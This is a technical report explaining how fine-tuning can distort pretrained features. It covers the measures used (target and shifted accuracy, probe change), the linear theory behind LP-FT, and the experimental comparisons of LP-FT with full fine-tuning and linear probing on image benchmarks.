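# Fine-tuning methods that preserve pretrained features: LP-FT, L2-SP and LDIFS

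## What fine-tuning changes and how preservation is measured

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset, using a smaller dataset for one task. The earlier training, called pretraining, can improve accuracy on that task considerably. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give an example in which pretraining on a larger image collection raises a common network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. But fine-tuning also overwrites some of what the network had learned, which can reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images and its performance on unrelated tasks.

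LP-FT, L2-SP and LDIFS aim to keep the gains from fine-tuning while limiting the loss of pretrained features. Each keeps the network near its pretrained state in some sense, but they differ in which part of that state they prioritize.

### Backbone, head and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and what each layer computes depends on numbers called weights. A large image network has millions of them. Training runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. A pretrained network's weights come from an earlier round of such training.

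In an image classifier, the layers before the last form the backbone (or feature extractor), which turns an image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. The last layer, the head, computes one weighted sum of the features per class and predicts the class with the highest sum. A new task usually has new classes, so it needs a new head, which normally starts from random values. A linear head can only separate classes with flat boundaries in feature space, so it separates two classes well only if the backbone already places them apart.

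There are two standard ways to train on the new task. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head, which takes little compute and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights but updates the backbone and head together, so the features can adapt. The difference in accuracy can be small or very large. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, the paper that introduced LDIFS. On photographs of house numbers, linear probing reached 65.5% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 97.3%. On satellite images, the figures were 95.6% and 98.8%. The practical reason to update the backbone is that training the head alone cannot make up for pretrained features that lack what the task needs.

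### CLIP and its zero-shot head

Many experiments on preservation use CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network jointly on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The training pushed each image's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from the vectors for other captions.

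This makes it possible to build a head without any labelled images. The text network encodes a phrase containing each class name, such as "a photo of a dog", and the resulting vector serves as the weights for that class. The model predicts the class whose text vector is closest in angle to the image vector. With this zero-shot head, the best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million training images. It did poorly on satellite scenes, traffic signs and counting objects, which is one reason people fine-tune it.

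CLIP is also convenient for this research because it can classify images before any fine-tuning. A network with a random new head has no meaningful accuracy on the target task before training, so researchers can only compare training methods with each other.

### Three quantities that can rise or fall

Target accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Papers often call it in-distribution (ID) accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues fully fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, it classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 91.8% for a linear probe on the same backbone.

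Shifted accuracy, also called out-of-distribution or OOD accuracy, is accuracy on the same task with inputs from a different source. STL, for example, is a separate collection of photographs with nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning beat the linear probe by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, the target data, but scored 2.7 points lower on STL (82.4% versus 85.1%). Testing on CIFAR-10 alone would not have revealed this loss. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data without changing those of other inputs in the same way.

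Forgetting is a separate effect, the loss of ability on other tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of landscape, and tested its backbone on German traffic signs before and after. A linear head trained to classify the signs reached 86.7% accuracy before fine-tuning, and a new head trained the same way reached 78.4% afterwards.

The evidence suggests that no single one of these quantities can stand in for the others. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear head to CLIP's features on ImageNet and raised target accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artistic renditions of the objects and 3.8 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The backbone's weights had not changed, so there was no forgetting in the sense of damaged features.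 Shifted accuracy fell because the new head had replaced one that handled the shift better. Freezing the backbone is also not always safer on shifted data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), linear probing had the lowest shifted accuracy of seven strategies, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%.

### Effective robustness

A model that is better at a task is usually better at it on shifted data too, which makes raw shifted accuracy awkward to interpret. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that models trained in the standard way fall close to a straight line when one plots shifted accuracy against target accuracy. (Both axes need a rescaling first, from an accuracy a to the logarithm of a/(1 − a).) The line gives a baseline β, the shifted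 accuracy one would expect from a model with a given target accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(target accuracy)

In their worked example, one model has 80% accuracy on the target test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another has 90% and 76%. Suppose the baseline predicts shifted accuracies of 68% for the first model and 80% for the second (illustrative numbers). The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4, but the second is the better one to use because it is more accurate on both test sets.

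So a high value does not by itself make a method better. Taori and colleagues looked at models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an image. On a test built from video frames, these models sat 6.7 points above the line on average. Yet their shifted accuracy was lower than that of comparable models without this training, by an average of 8.5 points for one common architecture. The training had reduced target accuracy so much that expected shifted accuracy fell further than actual shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also want a gain in "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes.

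Effective robustness can also mislead within a single training run. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked pretrained models epoch by epoch. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined, on some test sets to zero, while accuracy on both the target and shifted test sets kept increasing. Stopping at the peak would therefore have produced a model with lower accuracy on both. The baseline also depends on which target test set is used to draw it, which is why *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual version "single-ID". Effective robustness helps show whether a method does more than improve general accuracy, but it needs to be reported alongside both raw accuracies.

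### Probe change as a measure of forgetting

Forgetting is harder to pin down, since nobody has a list of what a model like CLIP can recognise, and outsiders often cannot get at the pretraining data. Mukhoti and colleagues get round this by choosing other labelled datasets and testing each one before and after. They freeze the pretrained backbone, train a linear head on the other dataset and record its test accuracy. They do the same with the fine-tuned backbone. The difference is the probe change, which they write as Δ_LP:

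probe change = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before

A negative value means forgetting. On the traffic signs, it was −8.39 points. An earlier paper, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), had already used the same difference, with the sign reversed, for networks that learn several tasks in a row. Both versions measure forgetting only on the datasets tested.

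With CLIP, an alternative to retraining a probe is to keep the zero-shot head and measure how far its accuracy falls. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because ordinary fine-tuning updates the image network but not the text network, so the image vectors can drift out of alignment with the text vectors even if images of different classes remain perfectly distinct. Suppose fine-tuning only rotated the feature space. Distances between images would stay the same, and a head rotated in the same way would give exactly the old predictions. Retraining a probe would recover that head and show no loss, even though the zero-shot head, which is not rotated, could fail badly.

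Their results for plain full fine-tuning on the satellite images show how far the two measures can part company:

| Other dataset | Change with zero-shot head (points) | Probe change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | −12.34 | −7.85 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | −17.99 | −5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | −24.64 | −9.78 |
| DTD (textures) | −7.13 | −5.85 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −6.39 | −8.39 |
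| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −7.76 | −1.32 |
| RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes) | −28.44 | −2.16 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −14.24 | −5.12 |

The average loss is 14.9 points with the zero-shot head and 5.7 with a retrained probe. The gap between the two is widest on RESISC45, the dataset most like the fine-tuning data. Presumably the satellite training moved the features of such scenes a long way but kept the scenes distinguishable. On traffic signs, the loss is larger with the probe, so the zero-shot figure is not just a harsher version of the same measurement.

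How much the model has lost on RESISC45 depends on how it will be used. The loss is about two points for a team that plans to train a new head for aerial scenes, but 28 for a team that keeps using the text-based head, because the deployed model does not include the trained probe. The main weakness of probe change is that it measures what a user could recover with labelled data and some further training, so it can be close to zero even when the model has become much worse at the task it was already used for.

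The same happens in networks other than CLIP. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports an experiment with three architectures. In one of them, training on a second task cut accuracy on the first from 86.9% to 47.5%. A linear model trained on the network's internal activations recovered much of the lost accuracy, and for two of the architectures it came within about one percentage point of the original. It did so partly by using activations from earlier layers, which the network's own head does not receive directly.

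A probe's score also reflects what the probe itself learns from the labels it trains on. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which studies methods for making a network unlearn a class, gives an idea of how much. A probe recovered the class 98.2% of the time from a network that had trained on it, and 45.1% of the time from a network retrained without it. Probe change removes some of this contribution by subtracting the "before" score, but the probe may not add the same amount both times.

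*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter probing design for networks trained on artificial sequences that follow a set of rules. Fine-tuning uses only some of the rules. The probe is trained on sequences that follow those rules, then tested on sequences that contain a rule dropped during fine-tuning. It can score well only if the network still represents the dropped rules, and does so in the same way as the kept ones.

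One can also measure forgetting without retraining the head. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), who proposed L2-SP in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, put the original head back on the fine-tuned backbone and tested it on the original task. After ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of dog breeds, ImageNet accuracy had fallen by 14.1 points from 76.7%. This drop includes any loss from a mismatch between head and backbone, which probe change excludes because the head is retrained, so forgetting figures from the L2-SP and LDIFS papers are not directly comparable.

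### What each method holds in place

LP-FT trains the head on a frozen backbone and then fine-tunes the whole network. Because the head already suits the pretrained features when full fine-tuning begins, the backbone tends to change less. L2-SP adds a penalty on the squared distance between the backbone's current weights and its pretrained weights. LDIFS instead penalizes changes in the features, which it measures by comparing activations at several depths of the network with those of the pretrained model on each fine-tuning example.

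The papers that introduced these methods judged them by different standards. Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT mainly for shifted accuracy, using ten shifted test sets. They also reported target accuracy but did not measure forgetting. Li and colleagues focused on target accuracy when labelled images are few, and their test with the original head was a secondary result. Mukhoti and colleagues focused on forgetting, which they measured by probe change. They also reported target accuracy, again using a linear probe, and compared LDIFS with LP-FT and L2-SP on the same ten fine-tuning tasks.

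## Why full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues explain why full fine-tuning can lose accuracy on shifted data using a two-layer linear model with a single output, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. They prove that if the pretrained features are nearly perfect, full fine-tuning from a random head leaves errors on shifted data that linear probing avoids. The proof relies on the fact that, under gradient descent, features change only in directions that the training data cover, and the head cannot grow unless the features grow with it.

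### The two-layer linear model

An input x is a list of d numbers. The backbone is a table B with k rows and d columns, and multiplying it by x gives the k features, Bx. The head v is a list of k weights. The prediction is

f(x) = v·Bx

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The true output has the same form, y = v⋆·B⋆x, so there is a backbone B⋆ and a head v⋆ that make no errors on any input. Multiplied out, they amount to a single list of weights w⋆, with y = w⋆·x.

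Pretraining supplies a backbone B₀ close to B⋆, and both matrices have orthonormal rows. The feature error ε is the distance between B₀ and B⋆, ignoring rotations, because a matching rotation of the head cancels them out.

The training inputs span an m-dimensional subspace S, which contains every input that can be made by scaling and adding them. Kumar and colleagues suggest d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100 as typical sizes. Half of the input directions then never occur in training, and many combinations of B and v fit the training data perfectly. The combination the network ends up with depends on where it starts. Target data lie inside S, while shifted data extend outside it.

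### Features move only where there are training data

Training minimises the sum of squared errors. If rᵢ is the error on training example i (prediction minus label), the gradient with respect to the backbone is

∂L/∂B = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Each training example contributes a multiple of its own input xᵢ to the update of B. If an input u is at right angles to all the training inputs, so that xᵢ·u = 0 for every i, then the update to Bu is zero at every step and the features of u stay as they were after pretraining. The features of the training inputs do change, and this uneven change is called feature distortion.

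The prediction for u changes all the same, because the head is shared. The head's gradient, 2 Σᵢ rᵢ Bxᵢ, contains the same errors and the same inputs as the backbone's, and this ties the two layers together. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, one quantity never changes:

vvᵀ − BBᵀ = constant

Here vvᵀ is the matrix of products of pairs of head weights, and BBᵀ is the matrix of dot products between the rows of B. With a single feature, the rule becomes v² − ‖B‖² = constant, so when the squared size of the head grows, that of the backbone grows by the same amount. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the rule for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them.

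### A worked example in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a drawing of two input dimensions and one feature. The numbers below were calculated for this report, for a similar case.

In this example, the true output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is B₀ = (0.707, 0.707). This feature is perfect because multiplying it by 1.414 gives (1, 1), the weights of the true output. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. The unseen input is (0, 1), and its correct output is also 1.

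Linear probing keeps the feature and solves 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. Its prediction for (0, 1) is 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

Full fine-tuning can also change the feature's first entry, b₁. The second entry stays at 0.707 because the training input is zero there. Gradient flow keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training stops when the prediction for (1, 0) is right, so vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.5v² − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is v = 0.884, with b₁ = 1.132. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.62.

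| Stage | Head v | b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, start | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, partway | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning, later | 0.750 | 1.031 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning, end | 0.884 | 1.132 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Linear probing, end | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods fit the training example exactly. Fine-tuning did so partly by increasing b₁ by 60%, so the head stopped growing well below 1.414. This smaller head is right for the enlarged b₁ but too small for the entry that fine-tuning left unchanged.

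### The lower bound on shifted error

Theorem 3.3 extends this to any number of dimensions. At every time t during fine-tuning, and up to a constant factor that the proof does not track,

√L_shifted(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_shifted is the mean squared error on shifted data. The factor σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It is positive only if they vary in every direction, including those absent from the training data.

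The initial head alignment error, φ, compares the starting head v₀ with the ideal one:

φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|

For a head that starts at zero, φ equals ‖v⋆‖². For a random head drawn from a normal distribution, Kumar and colleagues show that φ is unlikely to be near zero, whatever the variance. The larger φ is, the further the head has to move during training, and the more the features change as it does.

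The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the directions that the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. If cos θ is well above zero, inputs outside S can produce every pretrained feature, so any error in the head shows up on such inputs. If cos θ is zero, the bound gives no information. This happens in the example above if the training input is (1, 1). Fine-tuning then only rescales the feature and gets every input right.

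The proof assumes that fine-tuning predicts well everywhere and derives what this requires of the starting head. Fine-tuning leaves the features outside S unchanged, so good predictions there require a head close to v⋆. With such a head, good predictions inside S require features close to the pretrained ones. Because of the conserved quantity, both can hold only if the starting head already had nearly the right alignment. In the example, a head of 1.414 would force b₁ up to 1.581, and the prediction for the training input would be 2.24 instead of 1.

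The feature error has a minus sign in the bound, so worse features weaken it. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a plus sign, but they could not rule out that the error in the pretrained features and the error from fine-tuning cancel out. They think this is unlikely, but it happens easily in two dimensions. If the pretrained feature is (0.6, 0.8) and everything else stays the same, linear probing predicts 1.33 for (0, 1) and full fine-tuning predicts 0.73, by this report's calculation. Fine-tuning is then closer to the right answer because it shrinks a prediction that was too large.

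The guaranteed error can also be very small. Suppose the sizes are those suggested above, S is randomly oriented, the head starts at zero, ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and the shifted inputs vary equally in all directions. If we also set the untracked constant to 1 and ignore logarithmic factors, cos θ is about 0.6 and the first term in the brackets is about 0.015. A model that always predicted zero would have a root-mean-square error of 1, so the theorem guarantees only about 1.5% of that error, and only if ε, which can be as large as 2, is below 0.015. The actual error may be far larger than the bound. In the worked example, the bound is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.38. The theorem therefore shows that fine-tuning causes some error on shifted data, but it cannot explain the size of the losses in real networks.

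It also guarantees error in only some directions outside S. Kumar and colleagues conjecture a stronger version, using the smallest principal angle, that would cover every direction.

### Why stopping early does not help

In this model, early stopping can't fix the problem as it could if the cause were overfitting, because no good model exists at any point in training. The bound does not depend on t, since features outside S stay frozen and the conserved quantity stays constant throughout training. In the table, the prediction for (0, 1) rises steadily from 0 to 0.62, so stopping earlier would leave it further from 1. Training longer would not help either, because the error on the training example has reached zero and the parameters no longer change.

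Theorem 3.5 turns this into a comparison with linear probing, whose shifted error shrinks to zero along with ε:

L_shifted(linear probing) / min over t of L_shifted(fine-tuning at t) → 0 as B₀ → B⋆

The denominator is the error at the best possible stopping time, chosen with full knowledge of the shifted data. The result requires the useful feature directions to lie neither wholly inside S nor wholly outside it. A randomly chosen S satisfies this condition with probability 1.

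For normally distributed training inputs, linear probing beats every stage of fine-tuning, with high probability, when ε is below a threshold proportional to 1/(√k · log n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. A network with more features therefore needs them to be closer to perfect for this guarantee to apply.

### Why fine-tuning wins on target data

On target data, the ranking reverses when the pretrained features are imperfect. By Proposition 3.6, if no head on B₀ reproduces the true output, there are enough training examples to span S, and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum, then fine-tuning has lower target error than linear probing with probability 1.

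The reason is that a linear probe has only k weights with which to match the true output across m dimensions, and k is smaller than m. Suppose again that the pretrained feature is (0.6, 0.8), but now with two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled 1. The best head weight is 1.4, which gives predictions of 0.84 and 1.12 instead of 1. Fine-tuning can turn the feature towards (1, 1) and predict both labels correctly. In a two-layer linear network, every local minimum of the training loss is a global one, so fine-tuning that converges to a minimum fits all the training data. Because the model is linear, it then also predicts correctly for every other input in S.

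The theory therefore gives a trade-off only when the pretrained features are slightly imperfect. Fine-tuning is then better on target data, while linear probing can still be better on shifted data. With perfect features, both methods have zero target error and linear probing is better on shifted data. With poor features, it is unresolved which method is better on shifted data.

The condition about spanning S matters in practice because a very small training set does not fully cover even the target distribution. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear probing sometimes beat full fine-tuning on target data when there were very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on every dataset once there were more than 30 examples per class.

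### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires shifted data to lie outside the span of the training data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images, so these almost certainly span the whole space of possible images. The theorem therefore does not apply to this dataset if x is the pixels. Kumar and colleagues suggest treating a large network as approximately a linear model with one input dimension per weight. With millions of weights, there are many directions that the training data do not reach. The paper leaves the extension to that setting as future work.

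Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, take up part of it. They replace the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, a method known as the neural tangent kernel, and use the cross-entropy loss common in classification instead of squared error. The change in the features of an input x is then

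change in features of x = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head and δᵢ the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training example i. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a weight update made for xᵢ affects the features of x. With a linear backbone Θ is proportional to x·xᵢ, so it vanishes for inputs at right angles to the training data, and the result of Kumar and colleagues reappears. So the frozen features do not depend on squared loss.

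They depend on the linear backbone. In a deep network, Θ is rarely exactly zero because all inputs pass through the same weights, so the features of shifted inputs move too. The weaker claim that features move by different amounts for different inputs still holds, and Kumar and colleagues also observe this in deep networks. The approximation is accurate only while the weights stay close to where they started, which limits how well it describes severe distortion, since that involves large movements.

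Du and colleagues prove that the quantity is conserved for any differentiable loss. Their result is weaker for layers with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In that case, they prove only that the squared size of the weights entering each unit, minus that of the weights leaving it, stays constant. This still links the growth of the two layers, but it does not fix the whole table of products that the proof of Theorem 3.3 uses.

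Real training also takes finite steps on random batches, while vvᵀ − BBᵀ is exactly constant only under gradient flow. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same two-layer model with random noise added to every update, as in training that protects private data. With equal noise in both layers, the expected value of vvᵀ − BBᵀ drifts steadily, and faster for inputs with more dimensions. It becomes constant again if the head receives proportionately more noise than the backbone. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add such noise, so this result is more a reason for caution about the proof technique than evidence against distortion.

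A lower bound on squared error also does not imply that the network misclassifies any shifted image. In the worked example, 0.62 is a poor estimate of 1, but a classifier that used only the sign of the output would still get (0, 1) right.

φ does not fully capture the effect of the starting head. Because φ compares squares, a head pointing in exactly the wrong direction has an alignment error of zero. In the worked example, a head that starts at −1.414 also ends there, with b₁ at −0.707. The model fits the training example but predicts −1 for (0, 1). The theorem gives no positive bound here, although the error is much worse than with a head that starts at zero.

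The head's initial size matters as well as its direction. In the same example, a head that starts at 10 hardly moves, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 7.05. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) find a related effect on target error in diagonal linear networks, in which each input dimension has its own weight in each layer. They reset the head to a fixed size before fine-tuning. In their formula for the final solution, a large enough head outweighs the contribution of pretraining, so the network learns almost as if it had not been pretrained. The relative scale of the layers before pretraining also matters, because smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse and refine its features.

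The assumption of near-perfect features matters most, because people usually fine-tune when the features lack something. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) keep the two-layer linear model but drop this assumption. They show that training the head for longer beforehand makes the features move less, and argue that some movement is desirable when the features do not yet suit the task. They also note that a classifier's probabilities never match the labels exactly, so some error always remains to move the features away from their starting point.

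Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that must also learn a feature that pretraining missed. In their experiment, the true output depends on 21 features, and the network starts with 20 of them. It trains on 4,000 examples with 500 input dimensions. Linear probing cannot reduce the target error below a certain level because it cannot learn the missing feature. Full fine-tuning fits the training data almost perfectly but damages the 20 good features from the start, and training the head first only delays this damage. Their measure of damage resembles probe change, with the output weights refitted to the pretraining task, so it reflects forgetting more than shifted error.

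With 4,000 random examples in 500 dimensions, no direction is missing from the training data, so the damage must have a different source from the one in Theorem 3.3. It also appears in target error, where Proposition 3.6 would suggest that full fine-tuning does well. The nonlinearity accounts for the difference. A linear model that fits 500 independent inputs has only one possible prediction for any other input, but a ReLU network with over 10,000 weights can fit 4,000 examples in many ways, most of which do not preserve the original features. This suggests that distortion is a wider problem than the linear theory implies, and that a better starting head may not be enough to prevent it.

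The linear theory cannot settle that last point because it gives a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning from a badly aligned head, but no upper bound on the error from a well-aligned one when the features are imperfect. Kumar and colleagues tried to prove an upper bound and could not, because the path of fine-tuning has no closed form except in special cases. Ke and colleagues do obtain upper bounds with imperfect features, but for the training loss rather than the error under distribution shift. The one positive guarantee, Proposition 3.7, assumes perfect features, in which case a head from linear probing already makes no errors and fine-tuning changes nothing.

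## Training the head first: LP-FT

In the linear theory, full fine-tuning loses accuracy on shifted data because the head starts out badly aligned. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) first aligns the head by training it with the backbone frozen, then fine-tunes both. Practitioners already used LP-FT as a rule of thumb, but Kumar and colleagues proposed it as a way to keep accuracy under distribution shift.

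### The procedure

1. Freeze the pretrained backbone and train a linear head on the target task. Kumar and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the features, with a penalty on large head weights, and choose the strength of that penalty by accuracy on target validation data.
2. Copy the trained head into the network in place of the usual random one.
3. Unfreeze the backbone and train all the weights on the same data with the ordinary loss. Keep the version with the best target validation accuracy.

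The second stage usually works best with a lower learning rate than plain fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for full fine-tuning and rates ten times lower for LP-FT. The first stage adds little computation because it never updates the backbone.

The second stage of LP-FT uses the same loss as full fine-tuning, with no penalty for moving away from the pretrained network, so the pretrained weights matter only as a starting point. How far the network drifts depends on the errors the probe leaves, the learning rate and the length of training. L2-SP and LDIFS, by contrast, apply their penalties throughout training.

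### What Proposition 3.7 proves

Proposition 3.7 assumes that the pretrained features are perfect, meaning that B₀ equals B⋆ up to a rotation. Under this assumption, full fine-tuning from a random head has nonzero error on shifted data throughout training, while full fine-tuning from a linear-probed head has zero error throughout.

With perfect features, there is a head that fits every training label, and it is the only one if the training data vary along every feature. Linear probing finds this head, so every training error rᵢ becomes zero. Each term in the gradients for the head and the backbone has one of these errors as a factor, so both gradients are zero and the second stage changes nothing.

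The proposition covers only the case of perfect features, where LP-FT produces the same model as linear probing, so there is no reason to run the second stage. Kumar and colleagues present the proposition as a first result.

Some later theory makes the same assumption. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client then adapts the model to its own data. The proof assumes that the shared backbone is already perfect, so a client's probe finds the ideal head and fine-tuning again leaves every weight unchanged.

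A small example shows what can happen when the features are imperfect. Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the pretrained feature is (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), whereas a perfect one would have three equal entries. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1. The unseen input is (0, 0, 1), and its correct output is also 1. Solving the gradient-flow equations gives these final models:

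| Method | Head | First two feature entries | Predictions for training inputs | Prediction for unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.750 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.84, 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Full fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.063 | 0.94, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64 |
| LP-FT | 1.753 | 0.57, 0.57 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.05 |

LP-FT fits the training data as well as full fine-tuning, and its prediction for the unseen input stays almost the same as the probe's. The head was already close to the right size, so the backbone only had to even out the two entries that the training inputs involve. LP-FT works as intended in this example, but that does not prove it always will. If the third entry had been badly wrong, LP-FT would have kept the error, because neither training input involves that entry.

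### The ten-shift experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested whether LP-FT helps in real networks by training on six datasets and evaluating on ten shifted test sets:

- CIFAR-10, with shifted tests on STL and on CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of the original test set.
- Living-17 and Entity-30, which group ImageNet images into broad classes. The shifted images show different subtypes, such as brown bears and polar bears after training on black bears and sloth bears.
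- DomainNet, with training on sketches and testing on photographs, paintings and clip art.
- FMoW, a set of satellite images classified by land use, with training on North America and testing on Africa and Europe.
- ImageNet, with four shifted tests: a replica, artistic renditions, sketches and a set of unusually difficult photographs.

The ImageNet experiments used a CLIP vision transformer as the backbone. Those on the other datasets used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with pretraining suited to the data. For example, the FMoW backbone was pretrained on unlabelled satellite images.

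Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for both full fine-tuning and LP-FT, ran each three times, and used target validation data to choose the rate and the stopping point. On ImageNet, they tried three rates per stage and ran each setting once. To match compute there, they gave LP-FT five epochs of probing and five of fine-tuning, and gave full fine-tuning ten epochs. They did not use shifted data to choose any setting in the main comparison.

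The table gives accuracy in percent. FT is full fine-tuning and LP is linear probing.

| Training data and shifted test | Target, FT | Target, LP | Target, LP-FT | Shifted, FT | Shifted, LP | Shifted, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
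| Living-17 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, mean of four tests | 81.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average (six target sets, ten shifted sets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On average, LP-FT beats full fine-tuning by 9.6 points on shifted data and 0.6 points on target data. The target advantage comes entirely from DomainNet, where full fine-tuning did unusually badly. Without DomainNet, full fine-tuning averages 85.2% on target data and LP-FT 84.5%, but LP-FT still leads by 7.9 points on shifted data.

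FMoW and Entity-30 are exceptions to the general pattern. On FMoW, LP-FT scores 4.7 points lower than full fine-tuning on target data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may not have been good enough. On Entity-30, LP-FT scores 0.9 points lower than linear probing under distribution shift, although the 90% confidence intervals overlap.

Linear probing accounts for much of the gain on shifted data. LP-FT beats the probe by 5.6 points on STL and 10.8 on CIFAR-10.1, but the two methods score within about a point on Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW. On those four datasets, the second stage mostly raised target accuracy without losing what the probe had preserved.

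With other backbones, LP-FT lost some of linear probing's advantage under shift. With a CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17, shifted accuracy was 67.3% for full fine-tuning, 78.6% for linear probing and 77.0% for LP-FT. With a CLIP vision transformer, the figures were 81.5%, 87.6% and 86.1%. LP-FT had the highest target accuracy in both cases, but under shift it closed only 86% and 75% of the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing.

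In the ImageNet experiments, full fine-tuning used random crops and flips of the training images, while linear probing and LP-FT used plain centre crops. This difference could have favoured LP-FT, so Kumar and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning without the random crops and flips. Its accuracy fell on both target and shifted data, which means the random crops and flips do not explain why full fine-tuning did worse.

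Higher target accuracy does not fully explain LP-FT's advantage on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints where LP-FT and full fine-tuning both had 97.2% target accuracy. On STL, LP-FT scored 90.2% and full fine-tuning 81.8%.

### How far the features moved

If LP-FT works by reducing feature distortion, it should change the features less than full fine-tuning does. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between each validation image's features before and after training, then averaging over the images. On Living-17, the average distance for target images was 0.0188 with full fine-tuning and 0.0011 with LP-FT. For shifted images, it was 0.0167 with full fine-tuning and 0.0009 with LP-FT.

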